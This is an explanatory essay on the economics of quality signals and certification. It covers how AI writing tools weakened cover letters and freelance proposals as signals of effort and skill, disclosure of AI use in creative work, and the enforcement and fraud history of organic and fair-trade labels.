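Under some conditions, sellers reveal their quality without being forced to. *Certification Design with Common Values* credits this "unraveling" argument to several economists, among them Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who both published versions in 1981. Suppose sellers' quality runs from 1 to 10, each level is equally common, and buyers pay $1 per unit of quality. Every seller has a lab report that she can show or withhold but cannot forge. If nobody shows a report, every product sells for $5.50, so sellers at 6 and above are better off showing theirs. The remaining sellers average 3, so those at 4 and 5 show their reports, then those at 3, then those at 2. Only sellers at 1 still withhold their reports, so buyers can infer that a product without a report has quality 1.

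The argument holds only if every seller has a report. The same paper cites Dye's 1985 result that if some sellers don't know their own quality, bad sellers can pass for them by staying silent. In the example, if half of sellers have no report, a product without one sells for about $4.64, and the sellers at 1 to 4 who have reports don't show them. Similarly, many human authors kept no record of how they wrote a book, so a reader can't conclude much from their silence.

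It also needs reports that nobody can forge. As Arguedas and Blanco stress, these models assume that sellers may leave things out but cannot lie. If anyone can print a report, every seller will claim a 10, and buyers will ignore the reports and pay $5.50 for everything. Human authorship is especially hard to prove. Someone who generated a book with a chatbot can prove it by showing the chat, but usually doesn't want to. A novelist who wants to prove she didn't use one can offer only drafts and notes, which a determined cheat could fake.

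### When cheap talk or reputation is enough

A claim that is free to make and impossible to check can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want nearly the same thing. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how informative it can be in 1982. Suppose an editor asks an author how much of a manuscript AI drafted, and any share is equally likely. The author wants the editor to believe a figure 10 percentage points below the truth. An exact answer won't work, because the editor would add 10 points and the author would lower the figure further. But a vague answer can be honest. If the author can answer only "under 70 percent" or "over 70 percent", the editor takes these to mean about 35 and 85 percent. An author at 60 percent prefers to give the first answer and an author at 80 percent the second, so both tell the truth. The vague answer stops working if the author wants the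 editor to be wrong by 25 points or more.

Claims that buyers cannot check usually work poorly in a market for marks, because every seller wants buyers to believe the same thing, whether or not it is true. Such claims work better when sellers want different customers, as in Nelson's stomach-remedy example.

Reputation can deter lying as a fine would, if lies eventually come out. Repeat customers can't punish a lie about a credence attribute, which they can't check even after buying, but *Watching the Watchers* (Mahenc and Volle, 2019) shows that an independent monitor can make a firm's promises credible, even if the monitor sometimes makes mistakes.

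People other than official inspectors can expose a fraud, as the juice company discovered. Meerza and colleagues' model includes a basic chance that journalists, former employees or business partners will do so, whatever the inspectors do. That chance deters sellers more when they have more to lose. Suppose an author has 19 earlier marked books, each of which earns her an extra $20 because readers believe the mark. If one false claim would discredit them all, she has $380 at stake besides the $20 on the new book, and a 5 percent chance of exposure is enough to keep her honest. A producer who uses a new pen name for every title has only the $20 to lose, so without a fine he will cheat unless he is certain to get caught.

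### Claiming a good thing and admitting a bad one

Where readers value human work, people are tempted to add a "human-made" mark falsely and to leave off an "AI-generated" one. An AI label is therefore believable even without inspection, since hardly anyone would lie to make a product less valuable. But a missing AI label doesn't show that a work is human-made. Suppose that in the shop with 500 human and 500 AI works, 300 of the AI works carry an AI label. Every labeled work is AI, but so are 200 of the 700 without a label.

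The difference also affects which works inspectors have to check. For a human-made mark, they check the works that carry it, whose makers have usually registered and signed something, but for an AI label they have to check every work without one, including work by people who have never heard of the rule. If their test wrongly flags 4 percent of human work, they will accuse 20 of the 500 human authors in the shop, none of whom made any claim.

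*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* calculates when creators would disclose their use of AI. Its illustrations assume that the platform detects 60 percent of AI content and that viewers mark down a concealer's work by a further fifth if the platform exposes it. Under these assumptions, if there is no penalty, creators who use AI will label it only if their audience values labeled work at 77 percent or more of its unlabeled value. A penalty of half the work's value lowers that threshold to 19 percent, and a penalty of two-thirds makes everyone label. But the platform sets the penalty and takes a cut of what creators earn. Once AI content is good enough, the platform's most profitable penalty is zero, so, like the auditors in Gujarat, it has a financial interest in lax enforcement.

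People who used AI only a little may be especially reluctant to say so. McGurk and Khachaturov cite auction experiments in which even minimal AI involvement sharply lowered what people would pay for an artwork. An illustrator who used AI to clean up a background might therefore lose almost as much by admitting it as someone who generated the whole picture.

*Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of AI credits on social media posts, warns that an uploader could gain credibility by admitting to removing a minor object from an image while concealing that AI generated all of it. One creator in the study ticked "audio cleanup" on three posts that contained only images, though the researchers found no proof that anyone meant to deceive. They recommend that platforms keep creators' own statements separate from authenticated records, detector results and independently reviewed corrections.

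## Job applications after AI writing tools: a signal measured before and after

Freelancers who apply for coding jobs usually have no certifier to vouch for them. On Freelancer.com, a proposal tailored to the job served as a signal because it took effort to write, until AI tools could write one in seconds. The site kept records of applications, hiring decisions and finished jobs from before and after the change, so economists could measure how much the signal had been worth and how much of that value remained.

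### What a tailored proposal was worth

Workers on the site send a price with each proposal. The economist Anaïs Galdin says in the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. *Making Talk Cheap*, her paper with Jesse Silbert, analyzes the site's records of some 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. It compares the periods before and after the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

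A language model scored each proposal by answering nine questions with a 0, 1 or 2. Five questions concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post and understood how complex the task was. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. The tailoring questions counted double, and a proposal lost all its tailoring points if it was nearly identical to another one by the same worker. Scores ran from 0 to 18. In a small sample, disagreement between the model and a human reader was no greater than disagreement between two human readers.

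They used click records to measure effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and when they submitted the proposal. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied other jobs on the same platform and found that only about 6 in 1,000 applications won the job. At that rate, a worker needs about 170 applications to get hired once, which would take more than four hours at a minute and a half each.

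Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher (about 3 points) improved a worker's chances as much as a $26 price cut, on jobs where the average bid was about $150. This estimate compares applicants for the same job and accounts for price, reputation, country and response time. When the two economists split the score, they found that employers paid for tailoring but placed no detectable value on the generic qualities.

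Employers had good reason to favor tailored proposals. A given worker's proposals scored higher for tailoring when they took longer to write, and among hired workers, each extra point was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. When Galdin and Silbert accounted for effort, the link between score and success shrank by about 41 percent, and with a refined measure of effort it was no longer detectable. Tailored proposals were useful mainly because they showed that the worker had put effort into them.

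### The same signal after ChatGPT

After ChatGPT's release, proposals improved and employers paid less attention to them. The average score rose from 5.2 to 7.5, and to 11.9 for proposals written with an AI tool that the platform launched in April 2023. By spring 2024, employers valued a one standard deviation higher score only as much as a price cut of about $15. Because scores had also spread out, the value of each point fell by almost two-thirds. A high score also no longer predicted a five-star job.

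Proposal scores varied more after AI writing tools arrived, since some workers used AI and others still sent generic text. The reason for a high score also changed. Among proposals written with the platform's tool, those that took longer scored lower. Yet the time a worker spent still predicted a five-star job almost as well as before. Careful workers still did better work, but employers could no longer identify them by reading their proposals.

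The evidence on job success is weaker than the evidence on hiring. It covers only hired workers, and the later sample has 1,659 of them. The before-and-after comparison also has no control group, and AI was changing coding work itself during the same years.

### A simulated market without the signal

These records don't show whether employers ended up with worse workers, because nobody observes ability directly. To estimate ability, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT. Each worker in the model has an ability and a cost of doing the job, and chooses a price and an amount of effort. Effort raises the proposal's score, though luck also affects it, and effort is easier for abler workers. The employer sees the price, the score and the worker's profile, forms a belief about ability, and hires the worker who offers the best value, or nobody.

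They use the model to infer workers' abilities from their choices. The data show how much a worker's chance of winning rises with effort and falls with price. If a worker spent three minutes on a proposal when one minute would have been the better choice for most people, effort must have been easier for her, which in the model means she is more able.

By these estimates, employers would pay about $52 more for a worker whose ability was one standard deviation higher. The correlation between score and ability was 0.55. Reputation and the rest of a worker's visible profile explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. More able workers tended to have somewhat higher costs.

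Galdin and Silbert then removed the proposals from the model, so that workers competed on price and profile alone. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Average wages fell by 5 percent. Workers as a group lost 4 percent of their gains from the market, while employers gained slightly, because lower wages made up for the weaker hires. Total surplus, the combined gain of both sides, fell by 1 percent. **These figures are the result of a simulation, and nobody has observed them in the real market.**

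The simulation is also an extreme case. It assumes that proposals carry no information, though employers in 2024 still paid something for a good one. It holds everything else as it was before ChatGPT, so employers can't respond with interviews or paid trials. The result also depends on more able workers charging more. If they charged less than other workers, employers would hire many of them on price anyway. The able workers who lost most in the simulation were the expensive ones, whom employers hired 24 percent less often.

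### What employers looked at instead

Cui and colleagues studied the launch of the platform's AI tool more closely. Freelancer.com released it without notice on April 19, 2023, and only to workers on certain paid plans. Employers could not see who had access to it or who used it. The researchers analyzed 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023, and measured tailoring by how closely the keywords in a letter matched those in the job post.

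Letters written with the tool were better tailored by about 1.3 standard deviations, and workers who had previously written generic letters improved most. Access to the tool seemed to increase callbacks, meaning private chats started by employers, by about 5 percent, but Cui and colleagues don't consider that result robust. The effect on the whole market was clearer, with the link between tailoring and callbacks weakening by 52 percent and the link between tailoring and job offers disappearing.

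Workers who didn't use the tool lost out too. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 36 percent for their letters and by 70 percent for letters written with the tool. Some workers who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT instead, so not all of them necessarily wrote without AI. But an employer who can't tell the two kinds of letter apart has to discount both, much as buyers do in Akerlof's used-car market. Employers who had recently hired on the platform discounted tailoring by about half, and other employers by a little over a quarter.

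Employers instead gave 22 percent more weight to the platform's score for past work and reviews when choosing whom to contact. *Making Talk Cheap* similarly estimates that employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in reputation as much as a price cut of about $28 before ChatGPT and about $46 in 2024, so reputation gained more value than tailored writing lost.

Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the shares of jobs that employers filled and workers completed. These results conflict only weakly with the simulation, in which employers also filled almost as many jobs as before. The study observed about five months of a partial loss of the signal, and its baseline starts after ChatGPT's release, when employers had already begun to discount proposals. The steady wages do count somewhat against the simulated 5 percent fall.

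The two teams disagree mainly about reviews. Cui and colleagues think that work histories partly replaced the information in cover letters. But if profiles explain only 3 percent of the differences in ability, as Galdin and Silbert estimate, they can't have replaced much of that information. Settling this would require a measure of hired workers' ability that doesn't come from their proposals or ratings, and neither team has one.

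### Letters to four large firms

Freelance jobs are short, and employers can look up a worker's reviews. Graduates applying for their first full-time job have few reviews to show, so a cover letter may matter more. *Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) describes two field experiments on such letters. In the first, 137 students at two Dutch universities wrote cover letters to Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. The researchers randomly assigned some students to use ChatGPT and blocked it for the rest. Recruiters from the firms graded the letters without knowing there were two groups.

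ChatGPT improved students' application letters by more than 0.2 standard deviations, and helped weaker applicants most, but it didn't get them more interviews. Recruiters mainly looked for a clear letter that explained the applicant's motivation. ChatGPT improved generic parts such as the introduction and conclusion, but not the passages about motivation, even though students repeatedly asked it for help with them. It cut grammatical errors by 39 percent but used longer words, so the letters were no clearer overall.

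This result may no longer hold, because the students used ChatGPT 3.5, the best free version in spring 2024, and newer models write far better personal prose. With 137 people, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest effect on interviews.

In the second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues had 401 recruiters judge some of the same letters. Recruiters who had to guess which letters involved AI did no better than chance. Telling other recruiters which letters involved AI did not change the grades on average, but those recruiters rated the best human-written letters higher and were more likely to invite their writers. Strong writers are therefore worse off when recruiters cannot tell whether they used AI. The researchers estimate the resulting loss to the economy at up to 0.8 percent. Like the Freelancer.com figures, this estimate comes from a model.

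### When AI help makes an application more informative

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, argue that AI can also make applications more informative, depending on whom it helps. In their model, the quality of an application is the sum of the applicant's effort, expertise, luck and a personal boost from AI. Let E be the variance of expertise among applicants, N the variance of luck, B the variance of the AI boost, and C the covariance between boost and expertise, which is positive if experts gain more. An application then removes this share of an employer's uncertainty about expertise:

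share removed = (E + C)² / [E × (E + B + 2C + N)]

If E and N are both 1 and there is no AI, an application removes half of the uncertainty. An equal boost for everyone would change nothing, because employers could subtract it. If some people gain much more from AI than others (B = 2) and the gains are unrelated to expertise (C = 0), the share drops to a quarter. With B still at 2, the share is 8 percent if AI helps novices more (C = −0.5) and two-thirds if it helps experts more (C = 1), so in the last case the employer learns more than before AI existed.

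To find out which case is closest to reality, the researchers recruited 343 people online in 2023 to write pitches for a job or a start-up, in one field they had worked in and one they hadn't. Each person first wrote without ChatGPT and could then use it to improve the text. Another 801 people, with experience in hiring or investing, estimated how likely each writer was to have worked in the field. They knew which pitches the writers had revised with ChatGPT.

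The pitches became more polished and more alike. On average, evaluators put the chance that a writer was an expert at 45 percent with or without ChatGPT, but with it they found it harder to tell which writers were the experts. Cowgill and colleagues put the increase in screening errors at 4 to 9 percent, depending on the measure. The plain squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be chance. The clearer increases were about 4 percent in the evaluators' uncertainty and about 9 percent in the logarithm of the error.

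Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, by contrast, experts gained more from ChatGPT than novices did, and on one of two measures evaluators judged these writers more accurately when they had used it. The researchers suggest that someone who knows the English terms of a trade can guide ChatGPT even with weak general English. In these cases, writing help may reveal skill that weak English had hidden.

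In an experiment, Cowgill and colleagues found that ChatGPT made pitches more alike, but scores on Freelancer.com became more varied. This is probably because everyone in the experiment could use the tool, while only some workers on the platform did. In both settings, employers could learn less from the text about the person who sent it.

### Scientific papers

Journal editors and reviewers also use writing as a shortcut for judging papers, and AI has changed what they can infer from it. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 28,000 peer review reports and 2.1 million preprints, papers that scientists post before peer review. Scientists who began drafting with language models then produced 24 to 89 percent more papers, depending on their field and background.

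More complex prose went with a better chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. Promotional language showed the same reversal. According to *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, writing style is fast becoming uninformative just as the number of papers surges. An editor who knew which papers involved AI could still learn from the prose by counting complexity in favor of papers written without AI and against AI-assisted ones. For an editor who doesn't know, the two signals partly cancel out.

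The researchers expect editors and reviewers to rely more on authors' pedigree and institutions, though this is still a prediction. Such a shift would be unfortunate, since AI could otherwise help scientists without famous affiliations present their work well.

### Who gains when employers want costlier signals

When AI makes writing easy, employers and investors look for evidence that still takes effort to produce. Evaluators in the pitch experiment said they would pay 6 to 9 percent more, or about $2 a pitch, for a background check or market research, though they weren't spending their own money. In a follow-up survey, those who hire most often preferred interviews. But interviews also take employers' time, and Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* notes that a firm may have 250 or more candidates for one role, so it needs a quick way to decide whom to interview. One option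 is to look at a candidate's record of past work, which takes years to build but can be read in seconds.

The weaker signal from written applications favors people who already have a record. On Freelancer.com, workers who had never been hired there sent 13 percent of applications before ChatGPT and 21 percent afterwards. They had no reviews, and a carefully written proposal was one of the few ways they could compete with workers who did.

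The evidence that employers changed what they look at is stronger than the evidence that newcomers lost jobs as a result. Cui and colleagues found that reputation counted for more in callbacks but not detectably more in final offers. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the change in workers' chances of being hired depended far more on their ability than on their reputation, so the main losers were able people at every level of reputation.

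Freelancer.com may also be a mild case, because it limits how many applications a worker can send each month and shows employers detailed reviews of past work. Cui and colleagues warn that first-time job seekers and college applicants often have no such record, so employers and colleges have less other evidence to use when the writing stops being informative.

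## Organic and fair-trade labels: marks that buyers have never been able to check

Employers on Freelancer.com lost a signal they could once judge for themselves, but buyers of organic eggs never had one, because the eggs look and taste much like any others. Americans still spent more than $63 billion on organic products in 2021, according to the US Department of Agriculture, or USDA (2023), which runs the national organic program. The seal has relied on inspections and records since 2002, long enough to produce evidence of what they catch and what they miss.

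### How a farm earns the seal

Congress ordered a national organic standard in 1990, and USDA brought it into force in 2002. The standard mostly concerns how farmers work. Its main bans cover biotechnology, antibiotics, growth hormones and many synthetic chemicals (Congressional Research Service, *Organic Agriculture Standards*, 2025).

A farmer who wants the seal describes the farm's practices in a written plan and applies to a certifying agent, a private firm or public body that USDA has accredited. Farmers often hire the agent themselves, as the factories in Gujarat hired their auditors. Farms that sell less than $5,000 of organic food a year can call their produce organic without certification, but they can't use the seal. In January 2025 the program had 47,566 certified operations in the United States and abroad.

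The agent then sends an inspector to every certified operation at least once a year. The inspector looks at fields and storage areas and does a mass-balance audit, which compares the organic goods an operation grew or bought with the goods it used, stored or sold. If a farm has 100 certified acres that yield 120 bushels of corn each, it has grown 12,000 bushels, so if it sold 20,000 as its own, the other 8,000 came from somewhere else. The inspector also traces purchased goods back to the last certified business that handled them.

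Most farmers know when the inspector is coming. Certifying agents must also make unannounced visits to at least 5 percent of the operations they certify each year. If they visited only that minimum and chose at random, a farm would get a surprise visit about once in twenty years.

Agents can back up the paperwork with laboratory tests of crops and inputs for prohibited substances, and a 2012 rule made some residue testing compulsory. A farm that breaks the rules first gets a deadline to correct the problem. If it fails to do so, the agent can suspend or revoke its certificate, and USDA can impose a civil penalty of up to $22,392 per violation or refer the case for prosecution. Anyone can look up a farm's status in a public database, which the agent must update within three business days of a suspension.

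Since March 2024, every organic shipment entering the United States has also had to carry an import certificate giving its origin, quantity and product type.

### What laboratory tests show about the label

If organic labels had become mere decoration, organic food would contain pesticide residues about as often as other food. It doesn't. Medina Pastor, Carrasco Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *The 2024 European Union report on pesticide residues in food*, compiled 86,449 samples that national authorities tested in 2024, of which 5,939 had an organic label. Subtracting the organic samples from the totals gives the figures for everything else:

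| | Organic | Not organic |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 5,939 | 80,510 |
| No quantifiable residue | 80.4% | 56.8% |
| Residue within the legal limit | 18.8% | 39.7% |
| Residue above the legal limit | 0.9% | 3.5% |

Residues were 2.2 times as common in food without the organic label. But a test that finds no residues is weak evidence that an item is organic, since more than half of the food without the label has none either. Organic samples made up 6.9 percent of all samples and only 9.4 percent of those without residues.

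The comparison has several weaknesses, which don't all bias it in the same direction. National authorities pick samples partly by risk, so they test more of the foods that have failed before, and Medina Pastor and colleagues warn that the results don't represent the market. The organic samples also contain a different mix of foods from the others. Baby food, for instance, made up about 8 percent of the organic samples and little more than 1 percent of the rest. Food type matters a great deal. Across all the samples, 58 percent were clean, compared with 43 percent in the part of the program that covers twelve common foods, many of them fruits and vegetables.

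Different foods can't explain the whole gap, though, because organic samples had lower residue rates in every food category except animal products. The exception comes from copper, which organic farmers may use and which also occurs naturally and in animal feed.

Copper also complicates the 80.4 percent figure. Most of the substances that laboratories found in organic food are allowed under organic rules, occur in nature, or come from cleaning equipment or from pollution. The laboratories also found pesticides that organic farmers may not use, such as acetamiprid and boscalid, each in 2 percent of the organic samples they tested for it. Spray drifting from a neighbor's field, a shared truck and a false label can all produce the same laboratory result.

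The residue figures can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on fraud. If genuine organic food never contained residues and fakes contained them as often as ordinary food, fakes would have to make up 45 percent of the organic samples to account for the residues that laboratories found. The true share is presumably far lower, since most of those residues have innocent explanations. But the limit could be too low, because a careful cheat would choose grain without residues.

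A pesticide test is also only indirect evidence of how food was farmed. It can't show what a hen ate or whether she went outdoors, and a conventional crop may test clean because the chemicals had broken down by harvest. Still, organic food has a laboratory test that is informative on average, while the "organic literature" certificates now appearing on books have no such test.

### The grain that nobody questioned for years

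Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer, had certified organic fields and owned a grain brokerage in Iowa. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (2019), he sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain between 2010 and 2017, over 90 percent of it falsely marketed as organic. Some of it he bought from other growers, and some came from certified fields treated with unauthorized chemicals. In 2016 his sales equaled about 7 percent of the organic corn and 8 percent of the organic soybeans grown in the United States. In August 2019 a federal judge sentenced him to just over ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $120 million. Three Nebraska farmers who had supplied him received shorter prison sentences.

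Shoppers noticed nothing because they never saw the grain. Chickens and cattle ate most of it, and farmers sold the meat and other products as organic. A shopper would have had to doubt the label on a chicken because of corn the bird ate months earlier on another farm.

The livestock farmers who bought the feed could not tell by looking whether the corn had been sprayed. Checking Constant's paperwork would only have reassured them, since his certificate was real. He also mixed in some genuine organic grain, which The Counter's *In the largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history* (2019) describes as a simple way to mislead inspectors. According to the magazine, certifiers rarely tested the grain for pesticides.

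Constant's competitors reported him to federal investigators because he was selling organic feed for less than anyone could grow it. Buyers had seen the same prices, but a low price looks like a bargain to a buyer. His competitors knew what organic corn costs to grow, so they could tell that his was probably fake.

The trade had received a warning a decade earlier. Roseboro (2020), in *Major newspaper cites Organic & Non-GMO Report as first media outlet*, reports that in 2007 a soybean processor had a railcar of supposedly organic beans tested and found that one sample was 20 percent genetically modified. Constant had signed the shipping document. The processor lost $100,000, the state's organic certifier opened an inquiry that came to nothing, and USDA did not act. The test worked because genetic modification can be detected in the bean, so unmodified conventional beans would probably have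 passed.

In a second large case, James Wolf, a certified organic farmer in Minnesota, bought conventional grain by the railcar and resold it to an organic broker in Pennsylvania. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Superseding Indictment Charges Two Cottonwood County Farmers* (2023) puts the sales at more than $46 million between 2014 and 2021 and alleges that Wolf gave buyers copies of his genuine certificate. He made more than $19.6 million in profit, according to the office's *Cottonwood County Farmer Pleads Guilty in $19 Million Organic Grain Fraud Scheme*. Wolf was sentenced to three years in prison. Prosecutors told the court that they found the fraud only because the company that sold him the conventional grain went through a consolidation, according to the Star Tribune's *Minnesota farmer gets prison time for organic grain fraud scheme* (2023).

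Wolf's certificate was accurate, but it showed only that an agent had approved his farm. His buyers also took it as proof of where a given railcar of corn came from. A mass-balance audit, which compares a farm's sales with what its certified land could produce, is meant to close this gap. Constant sold at least 1.4 million bushels a year on average. Growing that much organic corn at 120 bushels an acre would have taken about 12,000 acres, and soybeans would have taken more because they yield less. Comparing his sales with his certified land would have given an inspector clear reason to question them. USDA says that stronger checks of this kind would have exposed both frauds earlier, which is plausible, although USDA was defending a new rule when it said so.

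Fines alone would have been a weak deterrent. Constant's grain sold for about $40,000 a railcar. If half of that was the organic premium, even today's maximum civil penalty for one violation would deter him only if he expected to get caught nearly half the time. Prison and forfeiture are much heavier penalties, but in both of these cases prosecutors could use them only after a lucky break.

A list of famous fraud cases makes inspectors look worse than they are, because frauds that run for years and end in court are the ones that inspections missed. When an annual visit catches a cheat early, there may be no trial or news story.

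### How much of it there is

Nobody knows the overall rate of organic fraud, but when USDA began to check organic grain from the Black Sea region more closely in 2018 and 2019, at least 180 operations there, 60 percent of the total, lost their certification. The checks included comparing the yields that farms reported with what their land could plausibly produce. The region's share of US organic grain and oilseed imports by value had already fallen from 49 percent in 2016 to 21 percent in 2018.

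In India, a government agency accredited organic certifiers until USDA withdrew its recognition of the agency. The country had 4,023 certified operations in late 2020, and after an 18-month transition only 1,471 had a new certificate from a USDA-accredited agent. Imports of Indian organic products fell by about two-fifths. USDA treats the drop as a sign of how much noncompliance there may have been. But some operations may have found recertification too expensive or too much trouble, so the 63 percent fall in certified operations is not a fraud rate.

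Guo, Kiesel and Sexton (2025), in *Investigating Organic Fraud in U.S. Grain and Oilseed Imports*, find that more grain arrives with an organic label when the gap between organic and conventional prices widens. This would happen if traders relabeled conventional grain when it was profitable, but also if the higher premium attracted genuine organic grain. The study accounts for European organic prices, which affect where honest sellers ship, but its results are preliminary.

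Complaints give a different picture because they depend on what outsiders can see. USDA received 732 complaints and inquiries in 2023. Of the 327 cases still open at the end of that year, 69 percent involved uncertified businesses that called their products organic, often on a website, and 12 percent involved fraud. Most of the visible cheating therefore happens outside the certification scheme, where a competitor or customer can search the database and find that a business isn't listed. The expensive cheating in the grain cases happened inside the scheme, where the businesses were listed, so the same search would not have exposed it.

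### The 2024 rule and the first import data

USDA's Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule applies mainly to the businesses between the farm and the shop. To show why, USDA describes how corn becomes organic eggs. A certified farm grows the corn, then an uncertified trader buys it, an uncertified warehouse stores it, and an uncertified broker arranges its sale to a feed supplier without either side learning who the other is. The corn then travels by truck, train and barge. Under the old rules, USDA had no direct oversight of most of these businesses.

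Some fraudsters deliberately used that gap. In a South Dakota case involving $71 million of falsely labeled grain and oilseeds, USDA revoked the business's organic certificates, and the people behind it set up new brokerage firms, which didn't need certificates. In 2017 investigators found three shipments of supposedly organic corn and soybeans from the Black Sea region, each weighing at least 36 million pounds. The shipments' transaction records showed that the growers weren't certified and had sold at conventional prices. By then about 21 million pounds of one shipment had been distributed, mostly to organic farms as feed.

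Since March 19, 2024, a USDA rule has required most brokers, traders and importers of organic products to be certified themselves. It also requires import certificates, mass-balance audits, unannounced inspections and supply-chain tracing, and certified businesses must have a plan for preventing fraud. USDA estimated that the rule would cost $14 to $19 million a year and bring benefits of $24 to $33 million.

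*Organic Insider* (2026), the newsletter of the USDA's National Organic Program, gives figures for 2025, the first full calendar year of import certificates. They break down organic imports by country and product, including goods that enter under ordinary tariff codes and so never appeared in the official organic trade statistics. Irregularities in the data led investigators to two importers of Chinese products, one dealing in plant extracts and juices and the other in frozen vegetables. Both had imported goods without certificates and then sold them as organic. The first couldn't show that its goods were organic, and its supplier was suspended. The second sent the products back out of the country.

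Another issue of the National Organic Program's *Organic Insider* describes how officials at the port of Long Beach turned away two shipments of pea protein, more than 21 tons in all. One had the USDA seal but no certified importer and no valid certificate. The other had its papers, as far as the account shows, but failed a laboratory test. Nothing in the account suggests that either the paper check or the laboratory test would have caught both.

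The new data make it harder to import fake organic goods carelessly, but it is less clear whether they stop a careful cheat, because a certificate is only as reliable as the agent who issued it. The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *USDA official* reports that Jennifer Tucker, who runs the program, said up to 95 percent of incoming certificates are valid. It also quotes a grain supplier who doubts that the fraud is under control. In October 2024, seven months after the rule took effect, USDA warned certifiers about suspicious soybeans from West Africa. The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Argentine exporter says organic grain shipments to the U.S. aren’t tested* describes a 2025 bill in Congress that would require USDA to set up tests for imported organic feed.

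The Congressional Research Service notes that USDA has struggled with the number of certificates and can't always trace goods that pass through a country whose organic standards the United States accepts as equivalent to its own.

Complaints rose from 732 in 2023 to 755 in 2025. The increase could mean more fraud or more reporting, so it isn't a sound basis for judging the rule.

### What shoppers pay for the label

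Economists can measure how much buyers value the seal even though the buyers can't check it. Yu (2023), in *The Value of Certification to Consumers*, used purchase records for 15 kinds of food from 24,000 households in ten US metropolitan areas between 2014 and 2018. Organic products cost between 6 and 69 percent more than similar conventional ones. Yu used people's choices between products at different prices to estimate how much extra they would be willing to pay for organic certification alone, which ranged from 4 percent for yogurt to 116 percent for eggs.

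Yu's explanation for this range fits the theory of signals well. For breakfast cereal, the ingredients, flavor and brand explain 81 percent of the variation in whether a product is organic, so a shopper could nearly guess it without the seal. For eggs, the size, color and grade explain only 17 percent. Shoppers would pay 18 percent extra for organic certification on cereal and more than six times that on eggs, where the seal is almost the only clue.

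Honest producers have the most to lose from a worthless seal. In a simulation without organic certification, shoppers lost the equivalent of only 1.43 percent of what they spend on organic products, but sellers of the formerly organic products lost 35 percent of their gross profit. Shoppers can switch to other food they like nearly as well, whereas a farmer who has already paid for organic methods can't get that money back.

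These estimates measure what people believe about the seal, and those beliefs were partly wrong. The purchases Yu studied overlap with four years of Constant's fraud. In one of those years, the grain he sold as organic, most of it falsely labeled, equaled 7 or 8 percent of the US organic corn and soybean crop. Hens ate some of it, and their eggs would have sold at the full organic premium.

In theory, the premium should fall when a fraud comes out, because buyers learn that the seal is less reliable than they thought. Guo and colleagues warn that organic fraud could set off Akerlof's spiral as more people hear of it. But shoppers who never heard of Constant had no reason to pay less, and sales did not collapse. Americans bought $47.9 billion of organic food in 2018, the year before the judge sentenced Constant, and the organic market that Yu describes had reached $57.5 billion by 2021. This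 is weak evidence that the premium held, because the pandemic sent people back to cooking at home in those years, and total sales can grow while the premium shrinks.

Fraud can hurt honest farmers long before shoppers hear of it, because grain falsely sold as organic adds to the supply and lowers the price. A group representing US organic corn and soybean farmers estimated that they would lose more than $250 million this way from 2015 to 2017, according to Common Dreams (2017). The group was lobbying against imports, so the figure is probably high. But the fraud does lower prices, which gave competitors a strong reason to report Constant.

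### Fair trade: a label that can be true and still not help much

A fair-trade label concerns what producers are paid. When the world price of coffee drops below a set minimum, buyers in the scheme must still pay certified producers at least that minimum, as *The Economics of Fair Trade* (2022) explains. Shoppers can't see what an importer paid a cooperative in Guatemala, just as they can't see how a farmer treated a field.

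Buyers respond to the label anyway. In *Consumer demand for Fair Trade*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015) put either a Fair Trade label or a generic placebo label on the two most popular coffees in a US grocery chain. The placebo was there because any sticker might draw the eye. Progressive Grocer's *Fair Trade on the Rise* reports that the experiment ran in 26 stores over six months. Sales were almost 10 percent higher with the Fair Trade label.

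Shoppers differed in how much they would pay for the fair-trade label. Sales of the more expensive labeled coffee held steady when the researchers raised its price by 8 percent, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30 percent when its price went up by 9 percent. Together, those changes would cut the store's revenue from the cheaper coffee by about a quarter. So some people will pay more for a promise about growers that they can't verify, but many others will buy the labeled coffee only if it costs the same.

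That extra money doesn't necessarily reach growers. De Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015) point out in *Fair Trade and Free Entry* that any cooperative that meets the rules can pay to be certified. But nobody promises to buy all the certified coffee at the fair-trade price. Suppose the scheme pays 20 cents a pound above the market price and certification costs 5 cents for every pound a cooperative grows. A cooperative that sells its whole crop as fair trade gains 15 cents a pound. If it can sell only half that way, it gains an average of 5 cents a pound, and at a quarter it gains nothing. As long as certification is profitable, more cooperatives will join, and each newcomer reduces the share that the others can sell as fair trade.

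*Fair Trade and Free Entry* uses data from an association of coffee cooperatives in Central America to show that the expected benefit to producers was close to zero. Some certified coffee was sold as ordinary coffee, and certification fees used up what producers gained on the rest. No one had to cheat for the label to mislead shoppers. The importer may really have paid the minimum price for the beans in a labeled bag, so the label was accurate, but a shopper who took it to mean that growers were better off was mostly wrong.

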